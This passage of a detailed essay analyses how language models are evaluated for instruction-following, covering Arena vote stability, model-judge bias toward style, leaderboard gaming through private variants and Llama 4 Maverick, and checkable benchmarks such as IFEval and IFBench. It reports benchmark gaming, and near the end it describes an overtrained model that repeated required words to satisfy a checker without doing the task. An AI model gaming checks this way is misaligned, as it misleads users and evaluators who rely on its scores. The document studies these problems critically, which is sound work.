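Removing the votes that most affect the ranking is a severe test. When Huang and colleagues instead removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575 of them, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. The Arena also publishes ranks that treat models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap. Under those ranks, they had to remove 29 votes to change the set of models in first place. The result also depended on how close the top two models were. With the second-placed model excluded from the data, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader.

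MT-Bench's top ranking was much harder to change. Claude overtook GPT-4 only after 92 of the 3,355 human votes were removed. Huang's team suggests that expert raters and carefully chosen questions explain the difference. The raters can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking was also fairly hard to change when a model judge supplied the votes (40 of 2,400 had to be removed). MT-Bench also compared only six models, which were far apart in quality, so a near tie at the top was less likely.

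These results are a good reason not to give much weight to first place when the runner-up is close behind, but they don't show that the votes measure the wrong thing. The same method changed the top team in a historical ranking of American professional basketball by removing 17 of 109,892 games, even though basketball scores do measure who wins. A stable ranking wouldn't prove that the votes are valid either, since voters who share a bias can produce one too.

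### Keeping only objective pairs

For LLMBar, Zeng and colleagues kept only pairs with an objectively better response, and two experts agreed on 75 of a sample of 80, the 94% in the table. This is a sound way to test a judge, but the high agreement is partly due to the selection. It shows that the researchers found clear cases, but is little guide to how often such cases come up. In Ouyang's sample of requests from OpenAI customers, more than half were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where two good responses can differ in many ways. Zeng's team acknowledges that LLMBar could be more varied and more like real use, and that it covers only single exchanges.

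Huang's team similarly recommends filtering out uninformative prompts, and doubts that subjective topics such as poetry and film recommendations can separate the best models. Filtering these out would probably make rankings steadier, but the rankings would no longer measure what matters to someone who mostly wants help with poems. Zhang and colleagues also remove divisive pairs from tests that use model judges, but they do so to keep the judges from giving lower scores to models for refusing an unsafe request or asking what the user meant.

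The high agreement on LLMBar may also be partly due to the question raters were asked. Its experts picked the response that better followed the instruction, while *AlpacaFarm*'s crowd workers picked the one they preferred. People might agree much more about instruction-following than about preference, even on unfiltered pairs. Asking the same raters both questions about the same pairs would show how much of the gap in agreement comes from the question rather than from how the pairs were selected.

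## Whether higher ratings go with higher scores on checkable tests

Another way to test ratings is to compare them with scores on instructions that a program can check. For example, a program can count the lines in a poem, and raters who disagree about the poem can still agree that it has fourteen. If ratings measure instruction-following, the models that people and model judges prefer should also score higher on these checks.

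Researchers usually compare the two kinds of score with Pearson's correlation. It is 1 if the models' scores on two tests lie on a rising straight line, −1 if the line falls, and 0 if there is no straight-line relation.

A positive correlation between ratings and test scores does not by itself show that the ratings measure instruction-following or generalisation. Larger models tend to write more smoothly, know more and follow instructions better, so ratings based only on smooth writing would still correlate with test scores. A weak correlation is also hard to interpret, because the ratings and tests may cover different skills, or the models may be too similar for either to separate them.

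### Eight models on four leaderboards

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer and colleagues compared the scores of eight leading models from 2024 on four leaderboards. Chatbot Arena uses human votes, and Arena-Hard uses a model judge. LiveBench and HELM mostly use questions with known answers.

| Pair of leaderboards | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
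| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The model judge agreed fairly well with human voters, but human votes matched scores on the tests with known answers more closely than the judge's votes did. A judge can apparently match people's preferences and still lose some of the information about correctness they contain.

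Eight models are too few to be sure of this. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.51 across eight models is compatible with a true value from about −0.30 to 0.89, and a correlation of 0.81 with one from 0.25 to 0.96. All eight were also strong models, which tends to lower correlations because noise can hide the small differences between them. In a severe case of this, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that differences between ten leading models accounted for only 1.9–4.2% of the variation in model judges' scores on three of four question sets.

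Feuer and colleagues write in their abstract that model judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction-following. The LiveBench correlations of 0.40 and 0.51 are moderate, so they seem inconsistent with that claim. But instruction-following is only one of LiveBench's six categories, so these figures are weak evidence about instruction-following either way. The claim depends more on a test that the researchers assembled themselves.

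### SOS-Bench and the Magpie model

Feuer's team combined 19 existing tests into SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark). Of its 152,380 items, 129,090 test safety and 22,550 test world knowledge, a category that includes maths, coding and reasoning. Only 740 test instruction-following, 540 of them from IFEval. The benchmark can therefore measure safety to within about 0.3 percentage points, but instruction-following only to within about 3.5.

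Versions of Llama 3 8B that were instruction-tuned on more data scored higher on all three parts of SOS-Bench, with the largest gains in instruction-following. This result counts against LIMA's claim that 1,000 good examples are enough. Arena-Hard scores did not follow this pattern. The trends were similar but weaker for a second base model, Mistral 7B.

Three of the tuned models then went through a further round of training, this time preference optimisation on about 60,000 examples. The method was DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. The table shows scores before and after this round. The judge score is roughly a win rate against an early version of GPT-4.

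| Instruction-tuning data | Judge score | Instruction-following | World knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

Magpie's judge score more than doubled. If we treat that score as a plain win rate, the gain is about 199 Elo points under the Bradley-Terry formula, so the new version would beat the old one about 76 times in 100. Its instruction-following score rose by 1.9 points, or about 14 of the 740 items.

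That rise could easily be noise. Each score has a margin of error of 3.4 points, and the margin for the difference between them is

√(3.4² + 3.4²) ≈ 4.8

The true change could therefore be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of nearly 7, though the margin is probably somewhat smaller because both versions answered the same items. A gain of 5 points would matter to users and might not have shown up on this test. But a developer who saw only the judge score could not have told such a gain from a small loss.

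All three models' judge scores rose, but their world knowledge scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points, more than the margin of error. Magpie also gained 5 points on safety, so its higher judge score came with one real improvement.

The models' final judge scores also correspond poorly to their instruction-following scores. Tulu before preference optimisation had the lowest judge score of the six versions and the second-highest instruction-following score. Magpie after preference optimisation had by far the highest judge score and the second-lowest instruction-following score. The correlation across the six versions is −0.58, but three related pairs of versions of one small model can't establish a negative relation.

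Feuer and colleagues also tried four other preference-optimisation methods on the UltraChat model. Of the five methods, the two with the lowest judge scores (10.6 and 11.5) had the highest instruction-following scores (42.4 and 42.9). The method with the highest judge score (15.7) had the lowest instruction-following score (38.6). These differences are again within the margin of error. The paper also gives two judge scores for the starting model, 9.2 and 4.36, without explaining why they differ.

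These findings cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one judged benchmark. The researchers didn't test larger models, and they note that an earlier study by Bai and colleagues found that only small models lost knowledge.

### A judge's marks for style

To find out what the judge was rewarding, Feuer's team rewrote Arena-Hard's prompt so that the judge had to compare the responses on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. The table shows how closely models' scores on each criterion matched their overall scores, averaged over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

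| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The researchers conclude that judges give style and completeness more weight than the other criteria. That may be right, but the same judge gave all of these scores in one reply, with the overall verdict last. The judge's general impression of a response could have influenced every score (a halo effect), and the style scores would then match the overall score even if style had not affected it.

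The style marks look more like a general impression than a measure of style. Judges were prompted to reward varied vocabulary and to mark down "unnecessary or long lists, generic introductions, and pat summaries". Yet the top-scoring model, Magpie after preference optimisation, wrote in the style they were meant to mark down. Its sample response to a question about building a chatbot opens with "What a fantastic idea!", has seven headed sections of lists and ends by wishing the user good luck.

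A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying qualities behind a larger set of scores, supports the same conclusion. In GPT-4o's judgments, correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on a single factor, which the researchers named quality. The results imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the marks for style and correctness. If the judge can barely separate the two, the 0.999 doesn't show which of them its ratings reflect.

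Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, later proposed measuring how fully a judge's marks on the stated criteria explain its overall verdict. They report that judges depart from their own rubrics, leaving part of the verdict unexplained. They also warn that a ranking can look very certain and still be mostly noise.

### One wrong fact and a rude tone

Changing the responses gives better evidence of cause than comparing scores. Feuer and colleagues made the top-scoring model's responses worse in four ways. In one version, they changed one important fact in each response by hand. For the other three, they had GPT-4o mini, which was also the judge, rewrite the responses to be repetitive, as short as possible, or sarcastic, without changing any facts.

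| Change to the responses | Loss of judge score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One wrong fact | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic | 96% |

These are shares of the original score, so a model that started at 40 would fall to about 35 with wrong facts and below 2 with sarcasm.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the changes differ in size. In the chatbot example, the wrong version changes one sentence of the original to recommend leaving the data inconsistent. A reader could miss that among several hundred words. The sarcastic version is rude in nearly every line, because the researchers had asked for a "jeering" tone that would annoy the reader. Many users would reject it too. A fairer test would put errors in as many sentences as it made rude.

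The loss for short responses is more telling because, according to the judge's prompt, short answers usually score higher on correctness and conciseness. Shortening the responses still lowered the model's score by almost two-thirds. Some of that loss may be deserved, since the short version of the chatbot answer omits most of the explanation.

The judge didn't reward every sign of authority. Adding references to the responses cut a model's score by nearly half, and the judge often called the references unnecessary. In *Search Arena*, by contrast, people favoured responses with citations even when the citations were irrelevant.

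In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) tested one possible fix, telling the judge to put accuracy first. The test used a newer version of Arena-Hard with 500 coding and maths prompts, fixed responses from two OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini), and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The accuracy-first rules moved GPT-4.1 mini's score by only half a point, from 53.45 to 52.96, but changed the result (win, loss or tie) on 26.9% of prompts.

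Most of those changes were noise. Running the judge again with the same rules changed 21.2% of the results but moved the total by only about a point, because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Yorke had no answer key, so we can't tell whether accuracy-first verdicts were more often right. Reruns also moved GPT-4.1 mini between 7th and 11th place among 28 models. Magpie's gain of 22.8 points is far larger than that noise, at least if Feuer's judge was about as steady as Yorke's.

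### Studies that found strong correlations

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from Feuer's team. They ran four Llama 2 chat models (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters) on 160 standard tests. More than 2,000 paid raters compared the models' responses with GPT-3.5's in about 11,000 single exchanges and 2,000 longer conversations. At least three people judged each pair on a scale from 1 to 7.

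Most of the tests correlated strongly with the human ratings. One of the strongest correlations was with a test of whether a model follows an instruction that goes against its usual behaviour, which is much closer to instruction-following than a general knowledge quiz is. But ratings of safety and of responses to adversarial prompts mostly fell as test scores rose, and ratings of language help, such as making a sentence friendlier, were unrelated to most tests.

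Four models are too few to measure these correlations precisely. Two unrelated rankings of four models will match exactly one time in 24, and Schaeffer's team compared 160 tests with 55 sets of human ratings, so some would be expected to match by chance. The models also came from one family and differed mainly in size. If ratings improve with size, they will correlate with any test score that also does, whether or not raters notice what the test measures. The team could predict a fourth model's ratings fairly well from the other three, but cautioned against reading too much into this result with so few models.

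The two studies conflict less than they appear to from their abstracts. Schaeffer's models were tuned similarly but varied in size, so they differed a lot in ability and probably less in style. Feuer's trained models were all the same size but were tuned differently, so they differed a lot in style and less in ability. If raters and judges respond to both ability and style, ratings should correlate strongly with test scores in Schaeffer's study and weakly in Feuer's. Ratings would then be a fair guide to whether a 70-billion-parameter model is better than a 7-billion-parameter one, but a poor guide to whether another round of tuning has improved either.

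Later studies have found strong correlations too, again with mixed sets of models. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), human preferences correlated at 0.86 with scores on Estonian exams and 0.80 with scores on defining words. The match wasn't perfect, since people preferred Gemma 2 27B, a fairly small open model, to GPT-4o. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) found a correlation of 0.851 between a full benchmark and users' overall satisfaction, and suggests that the remaining gap may come from users caring about qualities the benchmark doesn't measure. It covered only seven models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.98.

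These correlations also describe models as developers happened to build them. They may weaken once developers start aiming for the rating itself.

### Private variants on the Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the main study of what happens when companies aim for a high Arena rating. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at Cohere, which has its own models on the Arena, examined records of 2 million comparisons made between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish a score only for the one they released. Meta had 27 such versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. The researchers identified each model's maker by asking the model who built it, so some attributions may be wrong.

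Choosing the best of several scores inflates a rating even if the models are identical, because each score includes some luck. Suppose a company submits 27 copies of one model, and the standard error of each score is 10 points. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points above the model's true strength. More votes shrink the standard error and so the inflation.

The size of the effect in practice is disputed. In one passage, Singh's team reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but in another they reported about 50 points from 20 variants. Arena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the researchers had chosen the width of the bell curve from which the simulation drew scores, and that this width determined the result. Arena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.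 Even 11 points could matter among today's leading models, because their scores are close.

Singh's team also tried it on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a real difference. That is correct but doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that could publish only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, and even those margins overlapped slightly.

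Arena's other defence is that a benchmark is meant to help companies find their best model. This is reasonable if the best model is the one that voters like most. But if one of 27 variants leads because it is chattier and voters like that, it will keep its lead however many new votes are collected. New votes can remove luck from a score without testing whether the variant follows instructions better. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first replies didn't address how picking the best score gives companies an incentive to game the ranking.

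### Training on Arena data

Companies that test on the Arena also receive its users' prompts, some of which repeat from month to month. In a sample of about 197,000 conversations that Cohere's models received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. Most prompts did not repeat, but a company that has one month's prompts still has a good idea of what the next month's will be like.

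To see how much training on Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training data from the Arena. GPT-4o judged each version's responses to the Arena-Hard prompts against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

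The win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly. The researchers take this as a sign that the gains are specific to the Arena. Arena replied that no human had voted on any of these responses, so the experiment doesn't show that Arena data would raise a model's rating on the live site. The objection is fair, although Arena-Hard is useful because its results closely match Arena rankings.

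MMLU is also the wrong test of whether the model had learned to follow instructions. Tuning rarely adds much of the knowledge MMLU tests, and Zheng and colleagues saw a model's judge score double while its MMLU score barely rose. The Arena data might have taught the model to handle difficult requests better, or it might have replaced data that would have taught this more effectively, since the other data included instruction-following examples. Running IFEval on the three versions would have helped show which happened.

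### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison reported that Maverick was in second place, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, then added a correction saying that the version on the Arena was not the one Meta had released.

Arena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. Its responses were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena said Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the released version to the site, where it ranked 32nd, according to a post of 11 April quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind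 in benchmark rankings*.

Meta said it experiments with many versions and that this one was tuned for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. But Meta hadn't said the score didn't apply to the model people could download.

The drop from second to 32nd place shows how much tuning for voters can change a ranking. It doesn't show that the experimental version was worse at following instructions, or that its lead came from style alone, since Meta may also have improved its conversation in useful ways. To find out, someone would have to give both versions the same checkable instructions.

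Arena changed its rules after the two disputes. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), the ranking includes only models that the public can use, and if a model was on the site before its release, its score is preliminary until it gets enough new votes. Companies may still test several private variants, and Arena still gives them conversation data from those tests. The rules make it harder for a company to advertise a lucky score or the score of a model other than the one it released, but it can still tune the released model to suit the voters.

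## Whether high scores carry over to unfamiliar instructions

A cheerful tone doesn't affect the score from a program that counts words, but a developer can still train a model on the same instructions that the program checks. A high score then shows that the model follows those instructions, but not whether it follows others.

### How IFEval works

Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced IFEval, the best-known test of checkable instructions, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). They wrote 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, such as using no commas, writing at least a given number of words or ending with an exact phrase. They made 541 prompts by attaching one to three of these instructions to ordinary requests, having a language model remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and editing the results by hand.

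Such checks can be too literal. If the model has to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type break the exact match. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also tries the response without its asterisks, its first line or its last line, in every combination, and accepts it if any of the eight versions passes. This keeps an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but it also accepts a response whose first line takes it over a word limit.

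In 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, did so in 43.1% and 47.0%.

The program checks only the listed instructions. For example, one prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, with the name, location and year to be given in fewer than 487 words. The sample response answers in about a dozen words and passes. It would also have passed with the wrong name, because the program checks only the word limit for this prompt.

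### Fifty-eight new instructions

IFEval uses only 25 types of instruction, so a developer can attach them to thousands of new requests, mark the responses with the same programs IFEval uses, and train the model on the results. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that generating practice data is the most common way to raise IFEval scores, and that the developers of Nemotron-4 340B built theirs from IFEval's own list. By 2025, even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval.

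A model trained on the 25 types of instruction in IFEval may learn to follow each type without learning to follow instructions in general. It need not have memorised any responses, since it still has to read that commas are forbidden before it can leave them out. A high IFEval score can't show whether the model has learned the general skill, because IFEval tests only those 25 types.

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test how well models follow unfamiliar instructions. It has 58 new types of instruction, some taken from users' descriptions of what they had tried with models. Examples include writing every third word in French, using twice as many statements as questions, and using only words whose lengths are prime numbers. The team added these instructions to real user requests that had never been public, and people checked that each instruction suited its request. The test has 300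 prompts.

Several leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 32B, scored below 50%. The researchers conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning they had learned its instructions too narrowly to cope with new ones.

That is plausible, but the researchers also set out to write challenging instructions. Someone who had practised neither task would find it much harder to write in words of prime length than to avoid commas. The fall in scores from IFEval to IFBench therefore reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. A human baseline would help, because if people also scored about 45% on IFBench, the fall would be poor evidence that models fail to generalise. Newer models have replaced all of these since July 2025, so the older models' scores don't show how large the gap is now.

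### Training on more varied instructions

Pyatkin's team wrote another 29 types of instruction for training and combined them with IFEval's 25. They trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many responses and the result of the program's check serves as the reward. The table shows the percentage of instructions that the models followed, overall and in four of IFBench's categories.

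| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Counting | Format | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 45.3 | 35.2 | 7.0 | 13.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after | 92.2 | 44.6 | 53.1 | 64.3 | 48.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, after | 87.8 | 53.7 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 67.0 | 71.1 |

The paper also reports IFBench scores of 45.9 and 54.7 for the two trained models. Tulu's gain of 19 points is far more than chance would produce with 300 prompts. Both trained models beat most of the leading models of the time, but not OpenAI's o3.

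Some of the gain probably comes from overlap between the training and test instructions. The researchers describe the two lists as separate, but both include placing a keyword at a specified position in a specified sentence. The model also had to include a palindrome in training, and it has to include at least ten in the test. Most of the 58 types of test instruction have no match this close, so overlap is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

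Models scored higher on both IFEval and IFBench after training on prompts that combined up to five or six instructions, although the test prompts never combine more than three. The number of IFEval instruction types in the training data made little difference to IFBench scores.

A higher IFEval score didn't always carry over to IFBench. A copy of Tulu trained by reinforcement learning scored 10 points higher on IFEval than a copy trained by preference optimisation on the same prompts (89.7% against 79.7%). On IFBench, they scored 30.6% and 29.3% respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

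The best evidence that familiarity matters comes from an experiment that changed only the numbers in the training instructions. For example, one model was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. It did consistently worse than a model trained on the test's range, while a third model, trained on a wider range, did at least about as well as the second. All three took the same test, so its difficulty can't explain the difference. Even within one type of instruction, part of what a model learns seems to be tied to the numbers it was trained on.

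### The same request in ten versions

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, kept IFEval's types of instruction and made small changes to the prompts. A language model wrote nine variants of each prompt:

- Three only reworded the request.
- Three added another requirement, which was compatible with the original ones and didn't count towards the score.
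- Three changed a detail, for example from "at least 400 words" on sleeping well to "around 450 words".

The IFEval++ test gives a model credit for a case only if the model passes all ten versions of the prompt. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on IFEval++, GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 61.6% to 27.9%, and Qwen3 0.6B's from 58.0% to 22.2%.

Any model that makes occasional mistakes will score lower if it has to succeed ten times. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each version, independently of the others, it would pass all ten in

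0.959¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

or 66% of cases. It did better than that because its failures were concentrated in certain cases. For Qwen3 0.6B, the same calculation gives less than 1%. The falls are therefore no sign that models are unusually erratic, though someone who relies on a model every day will still meet the failures.

Rewording the prompt lowered performance the least. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, compared with 88.7% when a detail changed and 86.5% when the prompt had an extra requirement. Flawed variants may explain some of the remaining failures. A model judge screened the variants and caught nearly all the errors that the researchers planted to test it. But if 1% of the variants were impossible to satisfy, about 9% of the cases would be impossible for any model to pass.

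In a smaller trial, Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B the same requests with word limits from 50 to 800, in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many responses fail. A response of up to 600 words also satisfies a limit of 610, so the new limit can't have been harder to meet.

Developers can train for this test too. Tuning Qwen2.5 7B on further variants of IFEval's prompts raised its score on all ten versions above 45%, while tuning it on Alpaca's general instructions lowered the score slightly. The researchers removed only exact copies of the test prompts from the training data, so the model had probably practised on very similar ones.

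### Instructions that go against a habit

*Inverse IFEval* has 1,012 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, covering eight kinds of request that conflict with what models usually learn in training. In one prompt, the model must write three sentences with one, two and three typos respectively. In another, it must answer ten easy questions but may get only five right. Model judges mark the responses. The researchers chose the best judge and prompt template for each kind of request and gave the judges more detailed grading instructions. These changes raised the judges' accuracy from 88% to 98%, but the researchers seem to have measured this on the same examples they used to make the changes.

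The table shows scores on the English prompts for some of the 2025 models tested.

| Model | Overall | Code without comments | Deliberately wrong answers | Flawed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 75.7 | 82.9 | 78.9 | 56.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 67.2 | 80.1 | 90.3 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 54.2 | 79.7 | 58.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 82.9 | 30.8 | 51.9 |
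| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | 40.3 | 85.4 | 21.9 | 34.8 |

Models can override some trained habits much more easily than others. Every model in this test could usually leave comments out of its code, although models normally learn to include them. Some models had much more difficulty answering wrongly on purpose, and DeepSeek V3.1 scored zero on that task in English. Qwen3 235B without reasoning ranked 5th on IFEval but only 15th on this test, a weakness that its IFEval rank did not show.

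The flawed questions measure whether a model points out an error, which is different from following instructions. One asks how many televisions two workshops will assemble in 20 days if they make 36 and 40 a day. The total is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, so the model should point out that none of them is right. Doing so is useful, but a model that picks the nearest option has arguably followed the instruction more literally. Reasoning helped Qwen3 with five of the eight kinds of request, including requests for deliberately wrong answers, but its score on flawed questions was far lower with reasoning than without.

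### Five sizes of Qwen3.5

Farajidizaji and Raina (July 2026) measured how habit changes with model size in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*. They tested five Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on three tasks with three datasets each. The normal prompts asked for the right option in a multiple-choice question, the sentiment of a text or the answer to an arithmetic problem. The altered prompts asked for a wrong option, the opposite sentiment or twice the answer. As in the earlier experiments with reversed labels, the items stayed the same.

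Their failure rate covers only items that the model can solve:

failure rate = (items with the usual correct answer under both prompts) / (items with the correct answer under the normal prompt)

Suppose a model gets 150 of 200 multiple-choice questions right. When told to pick a wrong option, it still picks the right one for 120 of those 150, so its failure rate is 80%. The other 50 questions don't count, because a model that doesn't know the answer could pick a wrong option by accident and appear to be following the instruction.

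The table gives failure rates in percent for five of the nine datasets, averaged over three wordings of the prompt.

| Model | School reading | School science | Film reviews | Financial news | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 95.7 | 79.8 | 93.6 | 97.7 | 60.7 |
| 2B | 98.0 | 92.1 | 84.1 | 94.1 | 21.5 |
| 4B | 80.7 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 19.9 |
| 9B | 25.1 | 20.1 | 49.9 | 57.3 | 5.2 |
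| 27B | 4.2 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 17.7 |

On the reading test, the smallest model gave the usual answer to 95.7% of the questions it could solve, even though the prompt told it not to. The largest did so for 4.2%. A model that chose at random would fail on 25% of multiple-choice questions and 50% of sentiment questions, so the smallest models were still doing the usual task rather than just confused by the new instruction. They could score highly on the ordinary prompts. The 0.8B model, for example, classified 93.4% of the financial news correctly.

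The middle-sized models' results depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. All three wordings asked for the opposite sentiment, but the spread that Farajidizaji and Raina report for the 9B model on financial news implies that it failed on about 6% of items or fewer with one wording and on at least 85% with another. Its average of 57.3% therefore doesn't represent consistent success or failure at following this instruction.

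Arithmetic was the exception to the general improvement with size. On MultiArith, a set of 180 word problems whose answers the models had to double, the failure rate rose from 5.2% at 9B to 17.7% at 27B. The researchers suggest that the largest model sometimes goes back to the familiar task of giving the ordinary answer. The rise might also come from a difference in the problems counted. Each rate covers only the problems that model could solve, about 141 for the 9B model and 175 for the 27B model, so the larger model's rate includes problems that were too hard for the smaller one. Most of its 31 or so failures might be on those problems, if it had trouble solving a harder problem and doubling the answer in one go.

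The small models' low failure rates on arithmetic are also misleading. A response counts as a failure only if it gives the original answer, so a model that tries to double the answer but gets it wrong appears to have complied. The 2B model's 21.5% is also based on very few items, because it could solve only about 11 of the 180 problems.

Farajidizaji and Raina switched off Qwen3.5's reasoning. For multiple-choice and sentiment questions, they took the permitted answer with the highest probability of being the model's first word. Reasoning helped larger Qwen3 models on *Inverse IFEval*, so the small Qwen3.5 models might also do better with reasoning switched on. Farajidizaji and Raina tested only one family of models, and the results may differ in others.

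### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant results for the leading models of late 2026. The test has 544 prompts that most people would find easy, in 136 families of four similar questions. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front with no steam rising from them. Every family started from a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, so the scores don't show how often models fail on everyday requests.

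Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the five best of 18 models got 96–98% of single tries right. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4%.

As with IFEval++, scores inevitably fall somewhat when every try must succeed. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get four tries in a row right about 89% of the time and sixteen about 61%. The five models also solved every family when one success in four tries was enough, so they were able to do these tasks but sometimes failed.

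This is weak evidence about instruction-following. Only 52 of the prompts test strict formatting rules or prohibitions that go against a model's usual way of writing, and 73% of all wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting mugs, rather than from misunderstanding what the user wanted.

### Memorisation, habit, inconsistency and difficulty

If models succeeded by remembering familiar prompts, they should do better on prompts that resemble their training data. Dong's team tested something close to this by using perplexity, which is low for predictable text, to predict which prompts a model would follow. It did about as well as chance, scoring 0.497 for Qwen3 8B and 0.529 for Qwen2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This counts against memorisation of whole prompts, but it doesn't rule out narrow practice, because a prompt can have ordinary wording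 and still contain a type of instruction, or a number, that the model has never practised. Narrow practice is the better explanation for at least part of the gap between IFEval and IFBench.

Habit best explains the results of the smallest Qwen3.5 models, since confusion or random choice would not produce the forbidden answer 98% of the time. Habit explains much less about failures on IFBench, such as failing to write every third word in French. Few models can have a habit that prevents this, so difficulty or lack of practice is a more likely cause.

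Inconsistency is the best explanation when a model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. Dong and colleagues let models try each IFEval++ prompt several times and accepted any response that passed the check. With three tries, Qwen3 4B beat the single-try score of Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model in the study. The small model must often have been able to follow instructions it failed on a single try, though some of the extra successes may have been luck. Developers can use the same method, but only for instructions that a program can check.

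Difficulty is the hardest explanation to rule out when models score lower on unfamiliar instructions, because new instructions are often also more complicated. The experiment with number ranges avoids this problem by giving the same test to models with different training. Researchers could do the same for a whole type of instruction by comparing a model trained without that type to one trained with it. Pyatkin's team tried a version of this with IFEval's categories. Leaving out length limits or keywords lowered the overall score most, while leaving out capitalisation or formatting hardly changed it. Models therefore seem to need specific training for some kinds of instruction but not others.

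### What the checks leave out

Raters can judge instructions that no program can verify. Zhou and colleagues give the example of writing "with a funny tone", which has no clear standard. IFEval and IFBench leave out such requests, so a high score on them is no evidence that a model can be funny when asked.

Raters can also judge whether a response is useful. One of Pyatkin's training prompts is a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, with added requirements for at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, four keywords and five uses of the word "interview". An overtrained model wrote the five required words in bold over and over, without attempting the problem. A program that checks only the added requirements can reward this response, but any attentive rater would reject it.

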